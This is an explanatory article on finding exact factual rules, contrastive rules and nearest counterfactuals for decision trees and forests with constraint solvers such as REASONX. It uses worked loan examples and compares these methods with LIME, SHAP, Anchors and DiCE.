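# Exact decision rules and counterfactuals from decision trees by constraint solving, with minimum-confidence thresholds

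## What is being explained, and what does "exact" mean?

A decision tree is a model that sorts cases into classes by a sequence of tests on their features. For example, a bank could decide on loans with a tree that tests an applicant's income and debt and assigns a decision to each combination of results. Khouna, Emine and colleagues note in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) that ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees, remain among the strongest predictors for tabular data.

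Someone rejected by a decision tree may ask which conditions led to the rejection and what would have had to be different. Because a tree consists only of tests and decisions, these questions have definite answers that a constraint solver can work out. Given a set of conditions, the solver finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. Solver-based methods compete with better-known explanation tools such as LIME, SHAP, Anchors and DiCE, most of which try sample inputs on the model and estimate an explanation from the outputs.

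### One tree with four leaves

The running example is an invented decision tree trained on 500 past loan applications, each labeled with a loan officer's decision. It uses two features, income and debt, both in thousands.

Every inner node of a tree holds a split, a test that here has two possible results. The top split of the credit tree is income ≤ 40. The next split compares debt with 10 if income is at most 40, and with 20 otherwise. A path is the chain of test results from the top down to a leaf, the end point where the tree assigns a class.

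| Leaf | Conditions on the path | Class | Training cases with that class | Confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | income ≤ 40 and debt ≤ 10 | refuse | 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | income ≤ 40 and debt > 10 | refuse | 190 of 200 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| C | income > 40 and debt ≤ 20 | grant | 135 of 150 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| D | income > 40 and debt > 20 | grant | 30 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

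The last two columns come from class frequencies. Of the 100 training cases in leaf A, officers refused 70 and granted 30, so the estimated probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30, and the tree predicts refusal, the more likely class. Confidence is the estimated probability of the predicted class at a leaf. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), which describes a constraint-based explanation tool, uses the same definition. Coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy a rule's conditions. Leaf B holds 200 of the 500 cases, so its coverage is 0.40. Multiplying each leaf's confidence by its coverage and adding the results gives 0.85, the tree's accuracy on its training data.

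The debt split among the lower incomes does not affect the decision, since A and B both predict refusal, but it separates a group in which officers refused 70% of applicants from one in which they refused 95%. Some leaves are therefore much less certain than others. A minimum-confidence threshold accounts for this by excluding every leaf whose confidence is below the threshold from the search for explanations. A threshold of 0.8 would keep B and C.

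In an "oblique" tree, a split can involve several features by comparing their weighted sum with a threshold, for example income − debt ≤ 20. The conditions on a path are still linear inequalities, the form many solvers require.

### Rules and counterfactuals

The applicant in the examples has an income of 35 and a debt of 25, and falls in leaf B. A factual rule consists of the conditions on the path that an instance follows, with the class and confidence at its leaf. For this applicant it reads: if income ≤ 40 and debt > 10, refuse, with confidence 0.95. (A sufficient reason answers the same question in another way, with a minimal set of the applicant's feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are.)

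A contrastive rule gives conditions under which the model predicts a different class from the one the instance received. The paths to leaves C and D each give such a rule. A counterfactual is a single changed version of the instance that the model assigns to the other class. An applicant with income 45 and debt 15 falls in leaf C, so those values are a counterfactual for our applicant.

People usually want the smallest change that would alter the prediction. The nearest counterfactual is the one at the smallest distance from the instance, under a stated distance measure and stated constraints. Khouna and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem in which they minimise the distance from the instance to the new point, subject to the target class scoring higher than every other class by some small margin. The new point must also be plausible (it lies where real data occur) and actionable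 (the person could get there). A recommendation to become younger is not actionable. The nearest counterfactual may change if the distance measure or the list of permitted changes does.

A counterfactual here is a statement about the model's output for a changed input. The word has an older use in the study of causation, where it concerns what would have happened in the world if something had been different. State and colleagues therefore use the term "contrastive examples". Their caution is reasonable because an applicant who earns 10 more may also pay off some debt, and the tree doesn't cover that.

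An instance can also be under-specified, with ranges or unknown values for some features, so it is a region rather than a point. If we know only that an applicant's income is 35, the tree predicts refusal whatever the debt is. But if we know only that the debt is 25, the applicant may fall in leaf B or leaf D, which give different predictions.

### A forest of three trees

In an ensemble, a voting scheme combines the outputs of the trees. Khouna and colleagues give one formula for the common cases, in which the score of a class is a constant for that class plus the weighted sum of the scores that the trees assign to it. The ensemble predicts the class with the highest score. Under hard voting, every weight is 1, and each tree gives a score of 1 to a single class and 0 to the rest. Under soft voting, each tree gives every class a numerical score, so less confident predictions have less influence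 on the result.

The second running example is an invented forest of three one-split trees with soft voting. Each tree gives a score for "grant", and its score for "refuse" is 1 minus the score for "grant". The forest grants the loan if the mean score for "grant" is above 0.5.

| Tree | Split | Score if true | Score if false | Score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | income ≤ 40 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
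| T2 | debt ≤ 20 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| T3 | income ≤ 50 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The applicant's mean score is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.3, so the forest refuses the loan. Hard voting gives the same result here, three votes to none, but the two schemes can give different results. An applicant with income 45 and debt 25 gets scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, which have a mean of exactly 0.5, and two of the three trees favour refusal. If T1's upper score were 0.95 instead of 0.8, the mean would rise to 0.55 and soft voting would grant the loan, while hard voting would still refuse it.

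In a single tree, each decision follows one path, which anyone can read off. In a forest, the decision depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees with two leaves each allow eight combinations, two of which are impossible because no income is both at most 40 and above 50. A hundred trees with eight leaves each allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Many of these are also impossible, but there are still too many to list.

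One way to explain a forest is to replace it with something readable, such as a surrogate tree, which is a decision tree trained to imitate another model, either over all the data or around one instance. Fidelity is the share of cases on which a surrogate tree, or a single rule, agrees with the model. The other way is to give the forest itself to a solver.

### What the solvers solve

Solvers differ in the kind of problem they accept. Six families recur in work on trees.

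| Method | What it solves |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (SAT) | Finds true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, or proves that there are none |
| Maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) | Satisfies every "hard" clause of a formula and, within that limit, "soft" clauses of the greatest total weight |
| Integer linear programming | Minimises a linear function under linear inequalities, with variables that must be whole numbers |
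| Constraint programming | Chooses a value for each variable from its list of possible values so that all constraints hold, striking out impossible values along the way |
| Answer set programming | Takes a program of if-then rules and computes its "answer sets", the sets of facts that satisfy the rules and that the rules fully support |
| Constraint logic programming | Answers queries to a logic program while a solver checks that the constraints collected so far can all hold together |

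An integer program is "mixed" if only some of its variables must be whole numbers. *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* (Justin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this as the general case. It suits tabular data, in which income can take any value but the number of dependants must be a whole number. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a relative of SAT, handles formulas that contain arithmetic as well as logic.

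The choice of family depends partly on how well it fits the problem. In a MaxSAT version of the counterfactual problem, for instance, the hard clauses require a valid change of class and the weighted soft clauses set the penalty for each change. Numerical scores from soft voting are harder to express in pure logic, and Khouna and colleagues had to translate them into logical clauses to extend an earlier MaxSAT method beyond hard voting.

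Many of these problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and solvers have become much faster. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) cite speedups of three to six orders of magnitude for mixed-integer linear solvers since the early 2000s, from better algorithms and faster hardware combined.

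### What the heuristic explainers do

A heuristic explainer searches or samples for an explanation without a proof that the result is correct, complete or optimal. Most such tools have the advantage of needing only the model's outputs, not its inner structure, so they work on a neural network as well as on a forest.

LIME describes a model near one instance by a weighted list of features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate altered copies of the instance, obtain the model's prediction for each, and give more weight to copies closer to the original. They then fit a linear model with only a few features to those predictions. Its coefficients are the explanation, showing, for example, how much low income and high debt each count towards refusal. Explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies, took under three seconds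 on a laptop. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the instance, no linear model may describe it well, as the paper acknowledges.

SHAP also assigns a number to each feature, but bases it on the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value of "income" is the average change in the model's expected output when income becomes known, taken over all sets of other features that might already be known. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so the variant KernelSHAP samples some of them and estimates the Shapley values by regression. Vidal and Ferry point out that TreeSHAP, a variant for trees and tree ensembles, computes Shapley values exactly for one definition of the expected output. The result is still an attribution, which contains neither a rule nor a counterfactual.

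*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with an if-then rule. The rule's precision is the share of samples satisfying it that get the same prediction as the original instance, and its coverage is the share of all samples that satisfy it. A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a set threshold, which is 0.95 in the paper's examples. *MAnchors* (2025), a paper on speeding up the method, describes how the search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, so that precision tends to rise while coverage falls. On the credit tree, suppose that the samples follow the training data. The empty rule has coverage 1 and precision 0.6, because the tree refuses 300 of the 500 cases. Adding "income ≤ 40" raises precision to 1 and lowers coverage to 0.6, and the search stops. In general, Anchors must estimate precision from a limited number of samples, so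 it guarantees only with high probability that the rule meets the threshold.

Precision in this sense measures how well a rule agrees with the tree's predictions, whereas confidence measures how well it agrees with the recorded decisions. The rule for leaf B has confidence 0.95, because officers refused 95% of the training cases there, but its precision with respect to the tree is 1, because the tree refuses everyone in leaf B. When a tree serves as a surrogate, it learns from another model's predictions, so a rule's confidence is also its precision with respect to that other model on the training cases.

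DiCE searches for several counterfactuals at once. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that a person should get a range of feasible options. The method minimises a penalty for missing the desired class, plus the average distance from the instance, minus a measure of how much the counterfactuals differ from one another, with two weights balancing the terms (*Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method*, 2023). DiCE can therefore trade the desired class against the other terms, whereas the formulation of Khouna and colleagues requires every solution to reach that class. Vidal and Ferry class DiCE as a gradient-based search, and warn that such searches can return a change far larger than necessary, or find no feasible counterfactual where one exists.

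### True, complete, optimal

An exact method returns an answer with a proof that holds for the given model and constraints. The proof can concern three properties, and an answer may have one without the others.

Sampling can miss the inputs that make a claim about the model false. The claim that the credit tree refuses everyone with a debt above 20 is false, because an applicant with income 60 and debt 25 falls in leaf D and gets the loan. Someone who tested the claim only on applicants close to ours, with incomes between 30 and 40, would never find a counterexample, however many samples they drew. A solver looks for one anywhere in the range of possible inputs. For the rule of leaf B it finds none, because no grant path allows an income of 40 or less, and this proves the rule for every applicant it covers. The proof is only about the tree, so it holds even though officers granted loans to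 10 of the 200 training cases in leaf B.

An answer is also complete if it leaves nothing out. If the applicant asks for every rule that leads to a loan, the complete answer is C and D. If an explainer returned only C, the rule would be true, but the applicant would wrongly conclude that the debt has to come down to 20. State and colleagues describe some of their tool's answers as "correct but not complete" because, for features with whole-number values, the solver returns one best combination and does not list the others. Completeness also depends on the question, so with a minimum confidence of 0.8, C alone is the complete answer.

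Finally, an answer can be optimal, meaning that no better one exists. The counterfactual with income 45 and debt 15 is valid, but it moves each feature by 10, a total of 20. Income 41 with the debt unchanged also gets the loan, for a total of 6. A person who received only the first suggestion would face more than three times the necessary change. Khouna and colleagues cite heuristic searches on real ensembles whose counterfactuals were more than ten times as far away as the nearest one. They add that the errors may fall unevenly, so that one applicant gets nearly the smallest change and another a needlessly hard one. To prove optimality, a solver has to rule out every closer point, which often takes most of the computation. It can also stop early with a partial guarantee. A mixed-integer solver keeps a lower bound on the smallest possible total change as it runs, so if the best counterfactual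 so far has a total of 6 and the bound is 5, no other counterfactual can improve on it by more than 1.

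## How does a constraint solver extract the rules of a single tree?

REASONX, the tool that State and colleagues built, answers questions about a decision tree by turning the tree, the applicant and the question into linear constraints. Its upper layer, in Python, reads a tree from a standard machine-learning library, together with the instances and conditions that a user declares. It translates these for the lower layer, a program in the logic programming language Prolog with a solver for linear constraints over real numbers. The Python layer then turns the solver's results back into rules. The tree may be the model itself, as with the credit tree, or a surrogate for another model.

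### Turning paths into facts

REASONX stores each path from the top of the tree to a leaf as one Prolog fact, a statement that the program takes as true. Each fact contains the name of the tree, a variable for each feature, the conditions along the path, the predicted class and the confidence. In slightly simplified notation, the credit tree becomes four facts.

```
path(credit, [Income, Debt], [Income ≤ 40, Debt ≤ 10], refuse, 0.70)
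path(credit, [Income, Debt], [Income ≤ 40, Debt > 10], refuse, 0.95)
path(credit, [Income, Debt], [Income > 40, Debt ≤ 20], grant,  0.90)
path(credit, [Income, Debt], [Income > 40, Debt > 20], grant,  0.60)
```

The tree assigns each instance x a class f(x). For each class y, the translation must produce constraints c(x, y) that hold exactly when f(x) = y. Finding such constraints is called embedding the tree. In the credit tree, the embedding for the class "refuse" requires that either both conditions of leaf A hold or both conditions of leaf B do.

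The solver gives wrong answers if the paths miss a case or overlap. Without the fact for leaf D, it would report that nobody with a debt of 25 can get a loan. If the first condition of leaf C were income ≥ 40, an applicant with an income of exactly 40 and a debt of 15 would satisfy both a path to refusal and a path to a loan. State and colleagues note that the same format also works for a list of if-then rules, provided that exactly one rule covers each case.

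Linear inequalities require numbers, so REASONX encodes categorical features as numbers. The values of an ordinal feature, such as level of education, have a natural order, and REASONX codes them as consecutive whole numbers. The values of a nominal feature have no order, so each gets its own variable. If the bank also recorded housing, with the values own, rent and free, REASONX would create three variables. Each must be 0 or 1, and the three must add up to 1, so exactly one is 1. The split "housing = rent" becomes rent = 1 on one branch and rent = 0 on the other. Without the condition on the sum, a solver could propose an applicant who both owns and rents. REASONX derives all these conditions from the data types and converts the variables back into categories before it shows an answer.

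Some other embeddings first divide every continuous feature into intervals. State and colleagues avoid this because it would prevent the solver from reasoning about linear relations between features, such as income − debt ≤ 20.

### The query language

A query combines a few operators, each of which produces what State and colleagues call a theory, which is a set of alternatives. Each alternative consists of linear constraints that must all hold, and the theory is true if at least one alternative is true. Five operators are enough for factual and contrastive rules.

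| Operator | Theory it produces |
|---|---|
| inst(I, T, l, p) | One alternative for each path of tree T that ends in class l with a confidence of at least p, written in terms of the features of instance I |
| {U} | A single alternative that contains the user's own conditions |
| cross(E1, …, Ek) | Every combination of one alternative from each of the theories E1 to Ek, joined by "and" |
| sat(E) | The alternatives of E that can be true for at least one choice of values |
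| π(E), for a chosen list of features | The alternatives of E, restated in terms of those features only |

Two more operators, inf and relax, serve to find the smallest change.

The projection operator π removes some variables and keeps everything the constraints imply about the rest. For example, projecting income > 40 and income − debt ≤ 20 onto debt gives debt > 20. A value of debt satisfies the projected constraint exactly when some value of income satisfies both original constraints together with it.

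Because every operator returns a theory, the result of one query can become part of the next. The constraints also stay linear, since joining two sets of linear inequalities or projecting one gives another set of linear inequalities. A user who has received the conditions for a loan can therefore tighten them or reuse them in a question about another applicant. State and colleagues contrast this with explanation tools, which usually use separate procedures for factual rules and counterfactuals.

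### The applicant's rules

In the query for the factual rule, F stands for our applicant, with an income of 35 and a debt of 25:

```
sat(cross(inst(F, credit, refuse, 0), {F.income = 35, F.debt = 25}))
```

The last argument of inst is the minimum confidence, and a value of 0 includes every leaf. The inst operator returns two alternatives, one for leaf A and one for leaf B. The cross operator adds the applicant's income and debt to each. The sat operator then removes the alternative for leaf A, because the applicant's debt of 25 exceeds leaf A's limit of 10. The remaining alternative comes from leaf B, whose path and confidence form the applicant's factual rule.

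A constraint logic program finds its answers by backtracking. It keeps a store of the constraints it has accepted so far, which here starts with income = 35 and debt = 25. The program tries the facts in order, starting with leaf A. The condition income ≤ 40 agrees with the store, but debt ≤ 10 contradicts it, so the program removes what it added and tries leaf B. Both of leaf B's conditions agree with the store, which gives the first answer. If the user asks for more, the program finds no other fact with the class "refuse" and stops. The list of answers is then complete, because the program has tried every path.

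REASONX adds two refinements. First, it collects the conditions of a whole combination as data and tests a copy with fresh variables, because a test can fix a variable. If the program tested X = 0 and Y ≥ 1 − X directly, X would stay 0 for the rest of the computation. Second, it calls a mixed-integer routine to check that a solution exists in which whole-number features take whole values. For example, a real number can be above 2 and below 3, but a number of dependants cannot.

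For the contrastive rules, the user declares another instance, CE (for "contrastive example"), with the class "grant":

```
sat(cross(inst(F, credit, refuse, 0), inst(CE, credit, grant, 0),
          {F.income = 35, F.debt = 25}))
```

Two paths lead to refusal and two to a loan, which makes four combinations. The two with leaf A fail as before. The two with leaf B hold, and projecting them onto CE gives the two contrastive rules:

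- If income > 40 and debt ≤ 20, grant (leaf C, confidence 0.90).
- If income > 40 and debt > 20, grant (leaf D, confidence 0.60).

So far, the only link between CE and the applicant is that the tree gives them different classes. The user can add constraints to link them further. If the applicant cannot change the debt, the user adds CE.debt = F.debt, which rules out leaf C and leaves an income above 40 with a debt of exactly 25. If the user requires CE.income = F.income instead, REASONX returns no answer, which proves that no change in debt alone will get this applicant a loan. Other constraints can allow a feature to move in only one direction (CE.age ≥ F.age) or keep it within a sensible range.

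An added constraint makes the rule narrower than the leaf it comes from, but the leaf's confidence stays the same. Leaf D's confidence of 0.60 is based on all 50 training cases in the leaf, with debts of any size above 20. Loan officers may have granted loans to a larger or smaller share of applicants with a debt of exactly 25. REASONX separately reports the narrower rule's fidelity to the model, which is always 1 when the tree is the model.

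The user also has to declare a class for the applicant. If the user declares "grant" for an applicant whom the tree refuses, no path fits and the query has no answer. This happened regularly when State and colleagues tested trees of depth 3 on five data sets, most of them about credit. They declared the class recorded in the data, so the share of instances with an answer was close to the tree's accuracy. On the Adult Income census data, the tree had an accuracy of 0.802, and 82 of 100 test instances got at least one contrastive rule. State and colleagues treat this as a deliberate design choice. A user can still ask why the tree made a wrong prediction by declaring the class that the tree predicts.

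### Applicants with missing information

Since the solver works with constraints, it does not need a value for every feature. If we know only that an applicant has a debt of 25, the single user condition is F.debt = 25. Because inst takes one class at a time, answering the question requires two queries.

| Declared class | Leaf that fits | Leaf that fails | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | B | A, because 25 is not at most 10 | income ≤ 40 and debt = 25 |
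| grant | D | C, because 25 is not at most 20 | income > 40 and debt = 25 |

The two answers divide all applicants with a debt of 25 into those the tree rejects and those it approves for a loan. Sampling tools such as LIME and Anchors start from a complete instance, so a user would first have to choose an income, and the explanation would depend on that choice.

The same method works for oblique trees. State and colleagues give the example of a cup of water in a room at temperature T1, with a heater that adds T2. The tree predicts "liquid" if the sum T1 + T2 lies between 0 and 100 degrees, and "not liquid" otherwise. If we know only that the room is at −10 degrees, the solver can substitute this value and solve for the heater. The water is liquid if T2 is between 10 and 110, and not liquid if T2 is at most 10 or at least 110. (The paper prints the last bound as 100, but −10 + 100 is only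 90, at which the water is still liquid.)

A contrastive query can also include a partly known applicant. If the debt is 25 for both F and CE, and the tree predicts a refusal for F and a loan for CE, the solver returns an income of at most 40 for F and above 40 for CE. This answer applies to a whole group of refused applicants. The user could add another inequality to narrow the group, for example to those with an income of at least 30.

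### Two printed examples

State and colleagues demonstrate the tool on artificial data with two features and two classes of 1,000 instances each. They drew the classes from different normal distributions that a tree can separate almost completely, and trained a tree with a maximum depth of 3. Their example instance has feature1 = 1100 and feature2 = 661, and the tree assigns it to class 0.

| Rule | Conditions | Class | Confidence |
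|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | feature1 > 1004 and feature2 > −55.5 | 0 | 1.0000 |
| Contrastive | feature1 ≤ 1043.5 and feature2 ≤ −55.5 | 1 | 0.9974 |
| Contrastive | 466 < feature1 ≤ 1004 and feature2 > −55.5 | 1 | 0.9939 |

The factual rule has a coverage of 0.2493, so it applies to about a quarter of all cases. The contrastive rules must have a confidence of at least 0.8, and the list includes every contrastive rule whose leaf meets this threshold.

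They then add constraints, as a user might. If feature2 has to stay at 661, only the rule with feature2 > −55.5 can apply, and the answer is a line segment with 466 < feature1 ≤ 1004. If feature1 has to stay at 1100, REASONX prints "No answer", because 1100 is above the upper limit for feature1 in both contrastive rules in the table. Constraints accumulate until the user retracts them, so the authors had to retract the constraint on feature2 before trying the one on feature1.

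A more realistic example uses the Adult Income data, where the tree predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2023), in *Reason to explain*, treat the prediction as a stand-in for a credit decision. The applicant is 19 years old and has no capital gains. The factual rule predicts an income of at most $50,000, with confidence 0.9652, if capital gain ≤ 5,119, education ≤ 12.5 (on a numerical scale) and age ≤ 30.5. With a minimum confidence of 0.8, two rules predict an income above $50,000. The first requires a capital gain above 5,119 and at most 5,316.5, with confidence 1.0. The second requires a capital gain above 7,055.5 and an age above 20, with confidence 0.9882. If the user holds the age at 19, only the first rule remains.

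The band is strange because a capital gain of 5,200 would change the prediction, but a gain of 6,000 falls under neither rule. The tree probably learned the band from a small number of training cases. The contrastive rule's upper limit shows that it is unsafe to assume a larger gain is always at least as good. Someone who received a single counterfactual with a gain of 5,200, or a list of weights with capital gain at the top, would naturally make that assumption.

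### From 2023 to 2026

*Reason to explain* introduced REASONX to a broad audience, using the Adult example as its main illustration. At that stage, REASONX offered one distance measure for finding the nearest counterfactual. The paper stated that a thorough evaluation was still missing and listed surrogates for the neighbourhood of a single instance among the planned extensions.

*Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2023), a companion paper of the same year, describes the Prolog program. It already treats a theory as a set of alternatives and has operators for combining theories, removing impossible alternatives, projecting and minimising. But its inst operator takes only the name of an instance, and the user specifies the tree and the class elsewhere. The minimum confidence appears only in a footnote, as an optional parameter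 included because the conditions on a path don't always lead to the same class with a probability of 100%.

The 2026 paper keeps the five-part fact and formally defines the query language. The tree, the class and the confidence are now arguments of inst, so a single query can combine instances from several trees, each with its own confidence requirement. A query can also look for one contrastive instance that serves two different applicants. State and colleagues added another distance measure, a way to choose counterfactuals that differ from one another, and an estimate of how well a contrastive rule agrees with a model that the tree imitates. They also supplied the missing measurements, including comparisons with DiCE and Anchors. They still leave user studies to future work, so it remains open whether applicants or bank staff find the answers easy to use.

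### What a solver adds to reading the tree

Much of this seems possible without a solver. An instance with known values satisfies exactly one of the two opposite conditions at each inner node, so it ends in exactly one leaf. Our applicant reaches leaf B after two comparisons, and the factual rule is the record of those comparisons. Before the user adds any constraints, the contrastive rules are just the leaves with the other class. Even handling a range for one feature only requires comparing intervals, as long as each split tests a single feature.

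A solver becomes valuable when a condition links several features or several instances. Suppose our applicant can earn more only by taking a course and has to borrow the fees, so each extra thousand of income adds two thousand of debt. The constraint is CE.debt = 25 + 2 × (CE.income − 35). Any income above 40 then brings a debt above 35, which rules out leaf C. The solver returns leaf D with the condition debt = 2 × income − 45. The applicant can get a loan, but only through leaf D, which has a confidence of 0.60. A person can work this out by hand in a tree with four leaves, but would almost certainly miss something in a tree with hundreds of leaves and several such conditions.

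The solver also shortens rules by removing only the conditions that others on the same path already imply. If a path contains both income > 0 and income > 5, REASONX prints only income > 5. In tests on five data sets, the factual rules still averaged 2.99 to 3.00 conditions, practically the full depth of the trees. The average number of contrastive rules per instance ranged from 0.80 to 3.74 across the data sets, which is few enough for a person to read.

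### The cost of deeper trees

REASONX stores every leaf as a separate fact, so the work can double with each additional level of the tree. A tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 leaves. The work can grow faster when a query involves two instances. In the simplified program that State and colleagues print, `cross` builds each combination of paths before `sat` tests it. If half of the 1,024 leaves lead to each class, a contrastive query has 512 × 512 combinations to test, or about 262,000.

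The growth was measured on shallow trees that imitate another model of the Adult data. Each query included a search for the nearest counterfactual under the L1 distance, which adds up the changes in all features, and held race and sex fixed.

| Maximum depth | Contrastive rules per instance | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.86 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 6.51 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 12.48 | 0.261 |

The time grew slightly faster than the number of rules. A quarter of a second is short enough for interactive use, but at this rate of growth, much deeper trees would take too long. In a separate test, adding constraints reduced the number of rules but had little effect on the time. Storing each path as a separate fact helps to explain this, because the program must visit a path before it can reject it. REASONX also starts from scratch whenever the user revises a query.

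Memory also depends on the shape of the tree, because each fact repeats all the conditions from the top of the tree, including those it shares with its neighbours. State and colleagues give the total size as proportional to n log n for a tree with n nodes, but this holds only if the tree is reasonably balanced. The facts for a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contain 10,240 conditions, while those for the most lopsided tree with the same number of leaves, where one leaf splits off at each level, contain 524,799.

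As a remedy, the paper suggests writing one Prolog rule for each inner node and testing the constraints on the way down, but it does not implement this. With an income of 35, the constraint income > 40 would fail at the top of the credit tree, and the program would discard leaves C and D together. In a balanced tree of depth 10, a single failed test at the top would eliminate 512 leaves. However, the program would run more tests, because it would also run one at every node where both branches remain possible.

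The solver can also take the whole tree as one mixed-integer problem. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) describes both this approach and one that, much like REASONX, sets up a separate linear problem for each leaf. In the combined version, each leaf has a variable that is 1 if the instance falls in that leaf and 0 otherwise. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) uses such variables for ensembles too, and requires each tree's variables to add up to 1.

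A leaf's conditions must apply only when its variable is 1. For leaf A of the credit tree, the condition on income becomes income ≤ 40 + M × (1 − a), where a is the leaf's variable and M is a constant. If a = 1, this is the original condition, income ≤ 40. If a = 0, the limit rises to 40 + M, which excludes nobody if M is large enough. For example, if no income exceeds 200, M = 160 is enough.

The solver can then work on all the leaves at once. But it normally returns a single point, in which the variable that equals 1 identifies one leaf and thus one rule. To list every rule for a loan, the user has to exclude each leaf found and solve again until no solution remains. Separate facts are therefore better for listing all the rules of a tree of moderate size, while the combined problem is better for finding only the best answer.

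## How is the nearest counterfactual found in a single tree?

The nearest counterfactual can lie in any of the regions that the contrastive rules describe. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, write the search for it as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation:

```
minimise    E(x, a)
subject to  T(x) = y  and the user's constraints on x
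```

Here a is the applicant, x is the changed version of a, E is the cost of the change, T(x) is the class the tree assigns to x, and y is the desired class.

Many optimisation methods cannot handle the condition T(x) = y because they improve a solution by following a slope, and a tree's output is constant within each leaf and can jump at its edge. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada instead search each leaf with the desired class for the point closest to the applicant, then keep the closest of these points. The result is exact because every point with the desired class lies in one of those leaves. Justin and colleagues class the problem as mixed-integer optimisation, with the choice of leaf as the integer part. The method settles that choice by trying every leaf with the desired class.

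### When every leaf is a box

If each split tests a single feature, the conditions on a path only set lower and upper limits for individual features, so the leaf is a box (a rectangle when there are two features). As long as no other constraint links the features, the nearest point in the box can be found without a solver. A feature that is already within its limits keeps its value, and any other feature moves to the limit it violates. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada express this as the median of three numbers: the applicant's value, the lower limit and the upper limit. For example, the applicant's debt is 25 and the limits in leaf C are 0 and 20, so the new debt is the median, 20.

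The table shows the results under L1 and L∞ (read "L-infinity") for our applicant, who has an income of 35 and a debt of 25. L1 adds up all the changes, while L∞ takes only the largest.

| Leaf | Nearest point under L1 | L1 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | income 40, debt 20 | 10 | 5 |
| D | income 40, debt 25 | 5 | 5 |

These figures treat a value just past a boundary as being on it, so the L1 distance to leaf D is 5. It would be 6 if values had to be whole thousands.

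Under L1, the nearest counterfactual is in leaf D. Under L∞, the two leaves tie, and leaf D contains a segment of equally near points, with an income just above 40 and any debt above 20 and up to 30. The income has to rise by 5 anyway, so changing the debt by up to 5 does not increase the largest change. A counterfactual with 5 more debt is therefore as near under L∞ as one with the debt unchanged.

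Within a box, the same point is also nearest under L2, the ordinary straight-line distance. Across the whole tree, L1 and L2 can give different counterfactuals, because the nearest leaf can depend on which distance is used. Suppose one leaf requires a change of 6 in a single feature and another requires a change of 4 in each of two features. The first leaf is closer under L1 (6 versus 8), but the second is closer under L2 (about 5.7 versus 6). Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada conclude that the two distances give the same counterfactual for the whole tree, but this doesn't follow from their agreement within each box.

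The leaf-by-leaf method is fast even for large trees. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tested it on six data sets with single-feature trees of up to 25 levels, and the average time per counterfactual was never above 140 milliseconds. They also tested Feature Tweaking, an approximate method whose developers had claimed it was optimal for a single tree. On the two data sets with categorical features, it reached the desired class for only 28% and 22% of the instances, partly because it handles only continuous features and they had to round its answers to valid categories. On the other four data sets it always reached the desired class, but its counterfactuals were farther away on average than those of the leaf-by-leaf method.

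### When the solver becomes necessary

In an oblique tree, the limit for one feature can depend on the value of another. Suppose the bank granted a loan exactly when income − debt > 20. Our applicant has a difference of 10, so income and debt together have to improve by 10. Income has no separate limit, because an income of 40 is enough with a debt below 20 but not with a debt of 25. Under L1, the applicant can raise income by 10, lower debt by 10 or combine the two, and the total distance is always 10. Under L2, an equal split gives the shortest distance, with an income of 40 and a debt of 20.

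Each leaf of an oblique tree is a region with slanted sides. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada use a standard solver to find the nearest point in each leaf, solving a linear program for L1 distance or a quadratic program for L2 distance. Current solvers handle both easily if all features are continuous. In their tests on oblique trees, average times ranged from 2 to 810 milliseconds. The slowest case was the Adult Income data, where categorical features add many variables that must be 0 or 1.

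A user's own constraints can have the same effect in a tree with single-feature splits. Suppose an applicant can earn more only by borrowing money for course fees. The median formula still gives an income of 40 and a debt of 25, but that point violates the constraint linking income to debt, so the solver has to find another.

A whole-number feature on its own is easy to handle. If a leaf requires more than 2.5 dependants, the answer is 3. Similarly, a program can try each category of a categorical feature in turn if no condition links it to the other features. Otherwise the problem needs a mixed-integer solver. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found that letting the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values and rounding them afterwards could give a poor answer or one that the tree didn't assign to the desired class. For example, a solution with 0.4 for "own" and 0.6 for "rent" rounds to "rent", which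 removes the change if the applicant already rents.

### Writing the distance in linear form

REASONX handles all of these cases with linear constraints, but an absolute change, such as |x − a|, is not a linear expression. The standard remedy is to add a variable t for each feature, called a slack variable. For L1, the problem becomes:

```
minimise    t1 + t2 + … + tn
subject to  xi − ai ≤ ti  and  ai − xi ≤ ti   for every feature i
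```

The two inequalities keep each slack variable at least as large as the change in its feature, whether the feature rises or falls. Minimisation then pushes the variable down until it equals the change. In leaf D, the slack variable for income ends at 5 and the one for debt at 0. For L∞, a single slack variable s replaces all the others:

```
minimise    s
subject to  xi − ai ≤ s  and  ai − xi ≤ s   for every feature i
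```

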